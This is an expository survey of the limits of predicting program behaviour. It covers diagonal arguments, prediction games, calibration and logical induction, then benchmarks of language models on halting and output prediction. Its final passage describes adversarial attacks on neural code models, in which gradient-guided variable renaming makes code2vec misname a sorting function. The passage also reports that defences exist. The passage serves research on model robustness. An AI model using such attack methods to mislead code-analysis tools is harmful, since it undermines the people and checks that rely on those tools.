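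A person who cannot work out the prediction can still choose at random among n options, which leaves the predictor a 1 in n chance of being right. Scriven adds that a programmer could easily make a computer defy prediction in the same way.

Lewis and Richardson replied in 1966, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, that Scriven's argument has a hidden premise. The argument shows that the person is unpredictable in principle only if the predictor has all the computing time it needs and the person has enough time to repeat the predictor's calculation. But each has to work through the other's calculation, so how much time each needs depends on how much the other has.

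Suppose copying the other side's calculation takes 1,000 more steps than the calculation itself. A predictor with 11,000 steps can predict a person who has 10,000 but not one who has 12,000. No pair of budgets lets both sides finish copying each other, because each budget would have to be larger than the other.

For every predictor there is therefore a possible person who defeats it, and for every person with limited time there is a possible predictor who predicts that person correctly. Scriven needs the stronger claim that there is a single person whom no predictor could predict. Giving that person unlimited time doesn't make the argument work, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then neither would ever finish.

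The reply works well for programs. The time-limited diagonal program defeats its predictor by running slightly longer than the predictor does, so a predictor that runs longer still can run that program to the end.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The predictor wins if the choices match, and the evader wins if they differ. Either player can guarantee winning half the time on average by tossing a fair coin, and no strategy guarantees more. If both toss fair coins, neither can gain by changing strategy while the other doesn't, so the pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*.

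Brand and Dowe (2016), in *The IMP game*, studied programs that play matching pennies repeatedly. In each round, both programs read the record of who won the earlier rounds, and each outputs a bit. A player's score is the share of rounds it wins in the long run. A player may choose its program at random before the game starts, but the program cannot toss new coins during the game. Without this restriction, an evader could always win half the rounds by tossing a coin each time.

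Suppose first that both programs must always answer. Then each player can beat any fixed strategy of the other, as the following method shows for the predictor:

1. Number all the programs that always answer. The evader picks one of them, perhaps at random. Choose a number X large enough that, with 99% probability, the evader's program is among numbers 0 to X.
2. Store all those programs in the predictor.
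3. In each round, count the predictor's mistakes so far. If there have been d mistakes, run program number d on the record and predict its output.

If the evader's program is number 7, the predictor makes at most seven mistakes. It may settle earlier on another program that keeps giving the right bits, but after a seventh mistake it will copy the evader's program. Either way, its long-run score is 100%.

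The evader can use the same method and reverse the final bit. So whichever strategy one player fixes, the other has a reply that wins almost every round, with a probability as close to 100% as desired. For any pair of strategies, at least one player could do better by switching, so the game has no Nash equilibrium. Brand and Dowe compare it to a contest to name the highest number.

The predictor has to store a finite list of programs because no program can list all and only the programs that always answer. If one could, a predictor could work through that list and beat every evader. This is impossible because one of those evaders runs the predictor and reverses its answer.

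### When programs may run forever

A small change to the rules lets a single predictor beat every evader without any information about its opponent. Programs now output 1 by halting and 0 by running forever, so the predictor can use a list of all programs, which is easy to produce because programs are just texts. After d mistakes, the predictor runs program number d on the record, halting if that program halts and otherwise running forever. Against evader number x, it loses at most x rounds, because after x mistakes it runs the evader itself and its output then always matches the evader's.

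The evader can't use this method against the predictor. To win a round, it has to halt exactly when the predictor runs forever. It can run a copy of the predictor and loop forever if the copy halts. But if the copy never halts, the evader runs forever simulating it, and the bits match. When the predictor reaches this evader on its list, each program runs a copy of the other without end, so both bits are 0 and the predictor wins.

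Turing's theorem still holds, because this is not a total predictor. The theorem also means that no program can compute the record of wins and losses in general, although that record is well defined. If we impose a deadline and count any program still running then as 0, the evader can reverse that answer too, provided it has enough time to run the predictor until the predictor's deadline.

Because the record contains answers that no program can compute, a player can use it to learn about halting. Brand and Dowe demonstrate this with an opponent whose bits don't depend on the record. Suppose the opponent's bit for round k is 1 if the kth program on some list never halts and 0 if it does, and that the predictor can read its own past bits. Before a block of 1,023 such rounds, the predictor can use ten rounds to find out how many of the 1,023 programs halt. In the first, it runs all 1,023 programs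 in parallel and halts if 512 have halted. The next record shows whether it halted, and continuing this binary search gives the exact number. The predictor can then run the programs until that many have halted, and the others never will. It may lose the ten rounds, but it wins the next 1,023. As the blocks get larger, the share of lost rounds falls towards zero.

In the actual game the record shows only who won, so the predictor has to guess some of the opponent's bits to work out its own. If it guesses by coin toss and tries again after a failure, it succeeds with probability 1. No deterministic predictor succeeds against every opponent of this kind. Each one loses every round to a fixed sequence whose next bit is always the opposite of what the predictor outputs after losing all the earlier rounds. Random bits therefore provably help here, although they cannot help a total predictor do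 better than chance against its diagonal program.

### Sequences that a predictor cannot learn

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied predictors that must always answer. A program outputs an endless sequence of bits, and after each bit the predictor guesses the next. The predictor *learns* the sequence if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

Any sequence that a program can generate has a predictor that learns it, since the predictor can contain the program. But no predictor learns all such sequences. For any given predictor, we can write a program that always outputs the opposite of the predictor's guess based on the bits so far, so the predictor is wrong about every bit.

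A program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each guess is only slightly longer than the predictor. If the predictor is 1,000 bits long and reversing its guesses takes another 100, a program of 1,100 bits defeats it. So a predictor that learns every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to n must have complexity of at least about n.

Legg also proves that a complexity of about n is enough. The predictor stores h, the number of programs of at most n bits that generate endless sequences, which takes roughly n bits. To guess the next bit, it runs all programs of at most n bits until h of them have produced enough output, then copies the next bit from one whose output matches the sequence so far. Early on, the h programs may include one that will later stop producing bits, but eventually only the h programs that never stop will get far enough.

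A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros forever.

Sequences that require complex predictors take extremely long to compute. Legg proves that one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program generates the first n bits in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large n. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit from the first program whose output matches the bits seen. After 100 bits, this search takes up to about 6 × 10^60 steps.

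Mathematical proof is also of limited help in finding powerful predictors. For any consistent formal system that can express the question, there is a complexity level beyond which the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to that level. Legg estimates that this limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems. If a system could prove this for some predictor at a much higher level n, a short program could search for the proof and print the predictor. The predictor's complexity would then be little more than the length of the search program plus the few bits needed to write down n. But a predictor that learns all sequences of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n, so no such proof can exist.

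### A race for computing power

The programs in Legg's theorems generate their sequences without reading the predictor's guesses. Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* extends the results to evaders that do read them. For any computable time limit, there is a predictor that eventually wins every round against all evaders within the limit. This predictor uses a version of Legg's method that runs every short program with the guesses as input. There is also an evader that eventually wins every round against all predictors within the limit, because it can use the same program as that predictor and reverse the result.

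Hibbard concludes that the game is an arms race in computing resources. The proof requires the winner to have vastly more of them than its opponent, because the winner runs every possible opponent program up to a length that keeps growing. Having twice the opponent's computing time does not guarantee a win.

Hibbard studied smaller players by running games between predictors and evaders that used lookup tables to learn each other's behaviour. Over a wide range of settings, one side eventually took all the resources and kept them. But the rules enlarged a player's table when it won and shrank it when it lost, so an early lead tended to reinforce itself. More frequent random choices made the game stable. The results are more informative about contests in which winning brings resources than about prediction alone.

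Hibbard later proved in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* that the arms race also exists for machines with finite memory. A predictor can beat every evader with at most m internal states by simulating all of them, outputting the same bit as the first one on its list, and deleting any that outputs a wrong bit. There are 20^20, or about 10^26, ways to specify how a ten-state evader responds to each bit, and ten possible starting states for each.

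The predictor can learn much faster by predicting the bit that most of the remaining evaders output. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so the predictor makes at most 89 mistakes against any ten-state evader, though it still has to simulate about 10^27 machines.

Another approach is to compete with a limited class of predictors instead of trying to predict everything. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) does this for *primitive-recursive* predictors, which can be written using only loops whose number of passes is fixed before they begin. These predictors always halt, but they can be extremely slow.

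Leshem's predictor gives a probability for each next bit by taking a weighted average of the probabilities from a growing list of primitive-recursive predictors. It reduces the weight of those that do badly. The list grows so slowly that predictor 30 joins it only after about a billion rounds. On every sequence, the average error rate is eventually at most slightly above that of any primitive-recursive predictor.

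The guarantee cannot extend to all predictors that always answer. For any computable predictor that gives probabilities, Leshem constructs a sequence on which that predictor's expected error is at least one third per round, while another predictor makes no mistakes. A similar construction shows that Leshem's predictor cannot itself be primitive recursive.

An evader can run Leshem's predictor and always output the bit with the lower probability. The predictor then does no better than chance, but the theorem implies that no primitive-recursive predictor does better on that sequence either, because Leshem's predictor would have followed any that was right more than half the time in the long run. The same is true for any other evader that holds this predictor to chance.

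### What probabilities can achieve

A predictor that gives probabilities can aim to be *calibrated*, which is easier than being right about each bit. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast is 30%, and similarly for every other forecast.

A forecaster that makes no random choices cannot guarantee even calibration against an opponent that reacts to its forecasts. If it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster that can randomise will, over time, become as close to calibrated as we like, whatever the weather. The opponent may use all past forecasts and outcomes, but must choose the next outcome before seeing the forecaster's latest random choice.

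Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gave a simple method. Suppose the possible forecasts are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, each standing for a range of ten percentage points. The forecaster proceeds as follows:

1. If the record for some forecast falls within its range, use that forecast again. For example, use 45% if it has rained on between 40% and 50% of the days with that forecast. A forecast that has never been used also qualifies.
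2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts such that it has rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. Such a pair must exist, because the lowest forecast cannot be too high and the highest cannot be too low.
3. Choose between the two at random, giving more weight to the one with the smaller total error.

Suppose the forecaster chooses at random between 45% and 55%. Rain would improve the record of the 55% forecast and worsen that of the 45% forecast, and a dry day would do the reverse. The weights on the two forecasts make these effects balance on average, so the opponent gains nothing from either outcome. Foster points out that the random choice hides only the last digit of the forecast.

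An evader that contains the forecaster's code can calculate the weights, but it also needs the result of the random choice. If the forecaster uses a pseudo-random generator and the evader has the generator's seed, the evader can calculate that result too, and the guarantee no longer applies.

To measure how quickly forecasts become calibrated, researchers add up the errors for all the forecast values used. If it rains on 36 of 100 days with a 30% forecast, that forecast adds 6 to the total. Foster and Vohra's bound on the expected total after T rounds is a constant times T^(2/3). For a million rounds, that is 10,000 times the constant. In 2025 Dagan and colleagues lowered the exponent by an unspecified amount. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) proves a bound with an exponent of about 0.6629. With the same constant, this would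 reduce the bound for a million rounds by only about 5%.

Calibration does not require accuracy. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of weather that alternates between rain and sunshine. A forecaster who gives a 100% chance of rain for every rainy day and 0% for every sunny day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who always says 50%, but only the first gives any information about tomorrow. Against a successful evader, a calibrated predictor may end up forecasting near 50% indefinitely, which correctly reflects how uncertain the outcome is but doesn't help anyone guess it.

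### Logical induction

A deterministic program can also assign reasonable probabilities to the behaviour of programs written to defy its predictions. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues showed how in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their *logical inductor* assigns a probability to every mathematical sentence, such as "program 17 halts", and revises them each day while a separate process slowly proves theorems.

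The probability of a sentence works like the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A trader is a program that decides in polynomial time which tickets to buy and sell. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices. Each day, the program considers more traders and finds prices at which their combined trades make almost no profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The method is far too slow for practical use.

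The definition also requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader can gradually buy less as a price rises towards 50 cents, but it cannot suddenly switch from buying to selling when the price crosses 50 cents. This requirement ensures that suitable prices exist and lets the inductor deal with sentences that refer to their own probability.

For each day n, traders can buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents" is true. If the price is 30 cents, the sentence is true and buyers make 70 cents per ticket. If the price is 70 cents, the sentence is false and sellers profit. Traders could exploit either mistake if it kept happening, so the prices of these sentences must approach 50 cents as n increases. Whether each sentence is true then depends on a difference between its price and 50 cents that is too small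 for traders to exploit. With a threshold of 80 cents instead, the price approaches 80 cents.

The same reasoning applies to a diagonal program. Program n computes the probability that the inductor assigns, on day n, to program n printing 1. It prints 1 if this probability is below 50% and 0 otherwise. The inductor's probabilities for these programs approach 50%.

Logical inductors can also learn patterns among programs that run for a very long time. Suppose a polynomial-time program writes a new program each day, and all these programs eventually halt. The inductor's probability that the day's program halts approaches 100%, even if running it would take far longer than all the computation the inductor has done so far. If the programs never halt and the inductor's formal system can prove this for each one, the probability of halting approaches 0%.

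Some programs never halt, although the system cannot prove it. The probability the inductor assigns to such programs ever halting need not approach zero. But for any computable time limit, such as 2^(2^n) steps for program n, the probability it assigns to them halting within that limit does approach zero.

None of this solves the halting problem. The theorems describe long-run behaviour and don't establish when a probability will be close to its final value. They also apply only to lists that a program can write out quickly, and don't cover every program an attacker might choose.

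### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers in 1969. An agent chooses between taking only box B and taking both box A and box B. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if a predictor predicted beforehand that the agent would take only box B, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Philosophers mostly argue about which choice is rational, but the problem also raises the question of how the predictor could be accurate.

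If the predictor is right with probability a whichever choice the agent makes, agents who take only box B receive an average of $1,000,000 × a, and those who take both boxes receive an average of $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − a). Agents who take only box B do better on average when a is above 50.05%, so the predictor doesn't have to be very accurate.

The LessWrong post *Breaking Newcomb's Problem with Non-Halting states* (Slimepriestess, 2022) describes an agent named Marion who tries to predict the predictor. She takes both boxes if she works out that box B is full, and only box B if she works out that it is empty. If Marion and the predictor each simulate the other in full, neither simulation ends. One commenter objected that Newcomb's problem assumes the agent is predictable, so an agent who can defeat the predictor faces a different problem.

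Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven shows that this assumption requires the predictor to have enough time to finish simulating Marion, and Marion not to have enough time to finish simulating the predictor. Slimepriestess also describes a version of Marion who takes only box B if her calculation would never end. As another commenter noted, she cannot always tell whether it will end, but she can set a time limit. A predictor that runs for longer than her limit will correctly predict that she gives up and takes only box B, so it will put $1,000,000 there and she will get it.

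More computing power does not help a predictor if the agent always learns the prediction before choosing, for example because the boxes are transparent. There are only four ways to respond to the two possible predictions:

| Agent's rule | Which predictions come true? |
|---|---|
| Always take only box B | "Only B" |
| Always take both boxes | "Both" |
| Do what the predictor predicted | Either one |
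| Do the opposite | Neither |

An accurate predictor must therefore assume that the agent either cannot find out the prediction in time or will not always defy it.

The second assumption is reasonable for an agent who cares only about money. Once the agent knows what is in the boxes, taking both always brings an extra $1,000, so the agent takes both and the predictor can correctly leave box B empty. To defy the prediction "both", the agent would have to take only the empty box and give up $1,000. As in Scriven's argument, the agent will do this only if it values proving the predictor wrong more than the money.

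Secret random choices don't make the predictor accurate enough either. Against a defiant agent who can calculate the predictor's probabilities, the predictor is right at most half the time, just as a randomized predictor is against its diagonal program. That is just short of the 50.05% the problem requires.

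## How well current language models predict termination and output

Most programs are meant to do a job rather than to fool a predictor. Language models now often predict correctly whether such programs will halt and what they will print.

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models predict whether a program halts on every input. It uses 2,328 C programs from the termination category of SV-COMP 2025, a competition for software verification tools, and 65.6% of them halt on every input. The programs average about 6,000 tokens, and the longest has nearly 97,000.

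The test covered five models. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-32B and Meta's Code World Model (CWM) reason at length before answering, while GPT-4o does not. Each model could answer "halts", "can run forever" or "I don't know". A model that answered "can run forever" also had to supply a witness, which describes a path through the program that can repeat without end. The verification tool UAutomizer then checked the witness.

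The competition's scoring rule punishes mistakes heavily:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| "Halts", correct | +2 |
| "Can run forever", correct, with a valid witness | +1 |
| "Can run forever", correct, without a valid witness | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 |
| "Can run forever", wrong | −16 |
| "Halts", wrong | −32 |

### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a predictor thinks a program halts with probability p. If it answers "halts", its average score is

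2p − 32(1 − p) = 34p − 32.

The expected score from answering is positive only when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is above 32/34, or about 94%. At 90%, answering loses 1.4 points on average.

The confidence needed to answer "can run forever" depends on the witness. If p is the probability that the answer is wrong, and v is the probability that the checker accepts the witness when the answer is right, the average score is v(1 − p) − 16p. The answer must be about 94% likely to be right if the witness is certain to pass, and about 97.5% likely if only 41% of the predictor's witnesses pass. Below these thresholds, "I don't know" is the best answer.

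A predictor that always answers "halts" is right about 65.6% of the programs, but it loses about 9.7 points per program, since 0.656 × 2 − 0.344 × 32 ≈ −9.7. One that always answers "I don't know" scores zero. (The official total gives four categories of programs equal weight, so it differs somewhat from a plain sum over programs. The maximum is 4,079.)

Sultan and colleagues collected 20 answers from each model for each program and calculated two scores. The first uses a single answer picked at random. The second uses ten answers. If all the answers that state a verdict agree, that verdict counts as the model's response. Otherwise, the response counts as "I don't know".

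| Model | Score with one answer | Score with ten-answer vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

The three best tools in the competition were PROTON with 3,685 points, UAutomizer with 3,334 and AProVE with 2,219. With voting, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third.

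Voting replaces a model's answer with "I don't know" when its repeated answers about a program disagree. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right and the answers are independent, ten answers will all be right about 35% of the time and all be wrong about once in ten billion times. But answers from the same model are not independent, and if it makes the same mistake about a program every time, the vote will be unanimous and wrong. So voting does not turn the model into a three-way predictor, which can answer "I don't know" but is never wrong.

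Another common measure, the F1 score, combines the share of a model's verdicts of one kind that are correct with the share of programs of that kind that it identifies. A perfect score is 1. With single answers, GPT-5 scored 0.98 on programs that halt and 0.97 on those that can run forever. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and 0.96, and GPT-4o scored 0.73 and 0.49. Voting lowered Claude's scores to 0.94 and 0.89, because "I don't know" counts as a mistake in F1.

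The comparison with the tools is approximate. The tools had 15 minutes per program on four processor cores, while the models ran on different hardware and produced up to ten answers. On the other hand, the competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers does, but the models had to satisfy one particular checker, which may have lowered their scores.

### Correct verdicts with invalid witnesses

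Only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct "can run forever" answers came with a valid witness, compared with 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 25% and 31% for the other three models. Formatting errors explain little of this. GPT-5 made none, so its rejected witnesses were well-formed descriptions that UAutomizer did not accept as real endless runs.

Long programs seem to be a large part of the problem. Programs averaged about 4,900 tokens when GPT-5 gave a correct verdict with a valid witness, and about 10,400 when the witness was invalid. On 40 short programs with at most two inputs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a correct witness 80% of the time.

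The format of the requested answer also affects accuracy. On the same 40 programs, Sultan and colleagues asked for a condition describing exactly which inputs make the program run forever, such as "x is negative and y is 0". Claude's first answer was right 87% of the time. On 40 further programs whose conditions involve products or squares, this fell to 77%. Typical mistakes were overlooking a check before the loop or describing only some of the inputs that make the program run forever.

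Predictions also get less accurate as programs get longer. Programs that GPT-5 correctly predicted would halt averaged about 4,400 tokens, while those it wrongly predicted would halt averaged about 13,500. Every model scored lower on the longest third of the programs than on the shortest third.

GPT-5 made almost no mistakes in the groups of programs that test loops, arrays and recursion. It failed on 15% of one group of multi-threaded programs, which makes up about 6% of the test. In multi-threaded programs, several parts run at once and their steps can interleave in many ways. In most of these failures, GPT-5 wrongly claimed that a program could run forever. Program length may be correlated with the kind of program, so these figures don't show which of them causes the errors.

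### Rare endless loops

In *CWM*, Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) tested halting predictions on 230 short Python programs, half of which halt on every input. To build the set, they had a language model translate C programs from SV-COMP and another collection, then checked that each translation still had the right label. A model got credit for answering "can run forever" only if it named an input on which the program was still running after five seconds.

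CWM and Qwen3-32B each got about 94% right when they reasoned first. When they answered directly, they got 37% and 49%, no better than always answering "halts". The time limit makes the test slightly too easy, because when a program can run forever, a model may be marked correct for naming an input on which the program is slow but does halt.

Copet and colleagues were surprised by the high scores and warned against reading too much into them. The test programs are small and self-contained, and real software typically has hundreds or thousands of loops that end for every one that doesn't. Suppose one loop in 1,000 is endless and a predictor correctly classifies 94% of each kind. Among 1,000 loops, it will probably flag the endless one along with about 60 that end, so fewer than 2% of its warnings will be correct.

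### Two solved problems in one program

Medley and Manolios (2026), in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*, required proofs instead of verdicts. They tested two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, on functions that call themselves. The model had to propose a *measure*, a whole number computed from the function's inputs that gets smaller with every call and never goes below zero. If such a measure exists, the calls must end, because a whole number can't keep getting smaller without going below zero. The theorem prover ACL2s then checked the proposal.

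One of the harder functions takes two whole numbers, a and b. If 0 < a < b, it calls itself with 3a and 2b, and otherwise it stops. Both numbers grow, but b/a shrinks by a third with each call, so eventually a is at least b. In two of 20 attempts, gpt-oss-120b found a measure that proves the function stops, which is 3b/a rounded down, or 0 once the function is about to stop. While b/a is above 1, each call lowers 3b/a to 2b/a, a drop of more than 1, so the rounded value also falls.

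The starting set had 42 functions from a university course and past termination competitions. In one setup, gpt-oss-120b solved 70% of the course problems and 93% of the competition problems. ACL2s' automatic analysis solved 65% and 63%.

Medley and Manolios then built new functions by combining old ones. The simplest method, stacking, adds a switch to the inputs. The new function behaves like the first function if the switch is on and like the second if it is off. The switch never changes during a run. The sum of the two functions' termination measures therefore works as a measure for the new function, because one gets smaller while the other stays the same.

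The models often failed on these combinations even when they could solve both halves. For ten difficult stacked functions, the researchers estimated how often gpt-oss-120b solved each half separately. If these probabilities are p₁ and p₂, a model that splits the problem correctly should solve the whole with probability p₁p₂. On seven of the ten, the model matched or fell short of this rate, and explaining the construction in the prompt made no major difference. Ten hand-picked problems are too few to measure the size of the weakness, and newer models may not have it.

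The researchers used ACL2s to automatically split each function into its separate loops, then asked the model for a measure for each loop. Together, ACL2s and the model solved 39% more of the stacked problems than the model alone, and more than three times as many as ACL2s alone.

### Predicting what a program prints

CRUXEval (2024) was the standard early benchmark for output prediction. It contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. According to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the benchmark was filtered to keep only functions that an undergraduate-level programmer could work through mentally. For each function, one task is to predict the output for a given input, and the other is to find an input that produces a given output.

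CRUXEval no longer separates the best systems. CWM reached 94.3% on output prediction in 2025, and *Codoku* (2026) reports that a code-running agent based on GLM 5.2 solved all 1,600 tasks. The benchmark is still useful for testing models that must answer without running code.

Meta trained CWM partly on *traces* of more than 120 million Python functions. A trace records the value of every local variable after each line runs, and training on them lets CWM predict a run line by line. On CRUXEval, predicting the trace gave the right output 87.7% of the time, compared with 94.3% for reasoning in words and 66.6% for answering immediately. The predicted traces were less than half as long as the reasoning.

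Learning to trace programs can make a model better at predicting their output without making it a better programmer. In an experiment with smaller models, Copet and colleagues found that adding traces to the training data raised CRUXEval output prediction from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the models' success at fixing real software bugs barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%.

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, found that text causes many of the errors in CWM's traces. On CRUXEval, 46% of the outputs are text, but these account for 73% of the wrong predictions. CWM was right every time on 70 programs that apply five functions in a row to numbers, lists and other non-text data. With functions that transform text, it averaged about 95% on individual functions, but was right only 75% of the time for two in a row and 25% for five. If the errors were independent, it would have been right almost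 80% of the time for five in a row.

This is probably because CWM reads text as tokens rather than individual characters. The separator "-." is a single token on its own, but that token doesn't appear in "a-.-.b" because the characters are grouped differently. CWM then fails to split the text at the separator. Each change to a string can regroup its characters, which may explain why the errors build up so fast.

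Long runs cause another kind of error. Rahmani gave CWM programs that repeatedly rearrange the values of five variables. CWM's accuracy fell sharply beyond 64 steps, mostly because it wrote down the wrong next line of the program and then followed that line correctly. When given the right line at every step, CWM was still 90% accurate after 128 steps. GPT-5 also got worse as the programs got longer.

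*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, October 2026) reports scores for newer models. Its 400 test cases come from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. Each case pairs a short run of a program with a longer one. In one program, the short run goes through a loop five times and the longer run 1,002 times. Without using tools, the models had to predict the final output of both runs and, for the longer run, the values of certain variables at one point inside a loop and again just after that loop.

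| Model, with high reasoning effort | Short run, output | Longer run, output | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

Reasoning makes a large difference here too. With reasoning off or set to a minimum, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted 46.2% of the short outputs and 7.8% of the variables inside the loop. This fits the theoretical results on chains of thought.

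The lower scores on longer runs are not due to length alone, since a longer input can also lead to larger numbers, longer outputs and different branches of the program. The questions about variables require several values at once, in a fixed format. Errors were not consistently linked to the number of branches in a program's text.

On 120 questions about a network flow routine from NetworkX, a widely used Python library, GPT-5.6 Sol answered six correctly and the other models answered none. This result shows that scores on contest programs can differ greatly from scores on other real code, though a single routine can't represent library code in general.

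### Following the rules or following habit

A model might predict outputs well because it applies the rules of the programming language, or because the program resembles others whose results were in its training data. Changing the rules helps distinguish these explanations. If the instructions redefine "+" as subtraction, a model that follows them will predict 0 for 2 + 2.

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models by giving them the complete formal rules of a small language similar to C. Under the usual rules, the best models predicted variables' final values with up to 90% accuracy. Altered rules and more complex programs lowered accuracy by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points. When the models had to write out every step and the rule behind it, the best reached 35%.

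*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a task with much shorter answers, because long answers leave many chances for mistakes. The model only has to decide whether a program runs without an error and, if it doesn't, which rule it breaks. The dataset contains 491 valid programs and five faulty versions of each, with errors such as dividing by zero or using a variable before declaring it. One altered version of the language swaps the meanings of familiar symbols, and another replaces them with unfamiliar symbols such as stars and hearts.

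The strongest model, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, produced these results with one of the two styles of formal rules:

| Programs | Usual symbols | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 99% | 77% | 98% |
| Generated at random | 89% | 58% | 68% |

On the programs written by people, this model could evidently learn new symbols from the rules, but it had trouble when a familiar symbol had a new meaning, apparently because it tended to fall back on the old one. The trouble may be fairly narrow, since division by zero became harder to identify after the swap, and getting that one type of error wrong every time would by itself lower the score by about 17 points. Most of the other models did worse with unfamiliar symbols than with swapped ones, so they also had difficulty applying new rules.

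The randomly generated programs have a median of 786 lines, compared with 19 for those written by people, so the lower scores on the generated programs may reflect length as well as unfamiliar structure. The test included only open models of at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the best available in 2026. The test is also strict, because a model that describes the error correctly but cites the wrong rule number gets no credit.

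### Could the models have memorised the answers?

The SV-COMP programs and their correct labels are public, so they may be in the models' training data. Sultan and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain their results, because scores fall as programs get longer and GPT-4o does much worse than models that reason. But long programs are harder to memorise, and a model that reasons may make better use of what it has memorised. Their best evidence is that models could state exactly which inputs make a program run forever, since nobody had published answers in that form, but that test covered only short programs. They also report that renaming variables and functions did not reduce performance in the smaller Python test.

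Medley and Manolios criticise tests on public problems because a model may have memorised the answers. They instead combined pairs of existing functions into new ones, for which a model cannot have memorised a proof. It may still remember proofs for the two halves, which makes its failures on the combinations more striking. Chen and colleagues wrote new inputs for public programs, so a model is unlikely to have seen the exact outputs. It may know the algorithms well, but Chen and colleagues did not measure how much this helped.

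### From benchmark programs to arbitrary programs

High accuracy on programs that people wrote is weak evidence of the error rate over all programs, which depends on how we count them. Random programs may even be easier to predict. Finding the busy beaver value for Turing machines with six states and two symbols requires determining whether each of about 2.3 × 10^17 machines halts from a blank tape. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers had settled all but 1,094 of these by August 2026, mainly with automatic methods.

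Those that remain can be extremely hard. One of them, called Antihydra, is equivalent to this short program:

```
a = 0, b = 4
repeat:
    if b is even, add 2 to a and replace b by 3b/2 + 2
    otherwise, if a is 0, stop
    otherwise, subtract 1 from a and replace b by (3b + 3)/2
```

If b were even on about half the passes, a would grow by 0.5 per pass on average, so it would probably never return to 0. But as with the Collatz loop, this estimate treats the steps as random when they aren't, and nobody has proved that the program runs forever.

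Dos Santos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a system around the language model Gemini that examines runs of such machines, proposes rules that each summarise many steps, and proves the rules correct. The system found exact rules for 11 machines that nobody had analysed in this way before, but it is still unknown whether any of them halts.

Halting benchmarks leave out programs like Antihydra, however short they are, because nobody yet knows whether they halt. A model that answers "runs forever" for Antihydra is probably right, but that answer will not count towards its score.

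## Programs whose text misleads a predictor

A function called `sort` usually sorts something, so a predictor that looks only at the name will usually be right. But if someone wrote a thousand functions called `sort` that reverse a list, the predictor would be wrong about all of them.

Learned predictors rely on many regularities like this one, most of them harder to spot than a name. A programmer can break them by rewriting a program without changing its behaviour, or by making a small edit that changes what the program does. A programmer can also make the behaviour depend on a value that nobody else can feasibly find, which is a problem even for a predictor that reads the text perfectly.

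### Same behaviour, different text

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Researchers first studied them in image recognition, where tiny changes to the pixels can be enough. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, created them for programs. One of the models they attacked was code2vec, a neural network that predicts a function's name from its code. For a sorting function, it predicted `sort` with 98.5% probability. When the researchers renamed one variable from `array` to `ttypes`, it predicted `contains` with 99.97% probability. When they instead added an unused variable called `upperhexdigits`, it predicted `escape`. Both altered functions still sort as before.

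Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. To find these names, Yefet and his co-authors instead kept the weights fixed and calculated which new name would most raise the score of a wrong answer they had chosen. This requires access to the network's weights, or to those of a similar network. Across three types of network, the method produced the chosen wrong answer in up to 89% of attempts and some wrong answer in up to 94%. Some defences made the attacks much less successful and reduced accuracy on unaltered programs by only about 2%.

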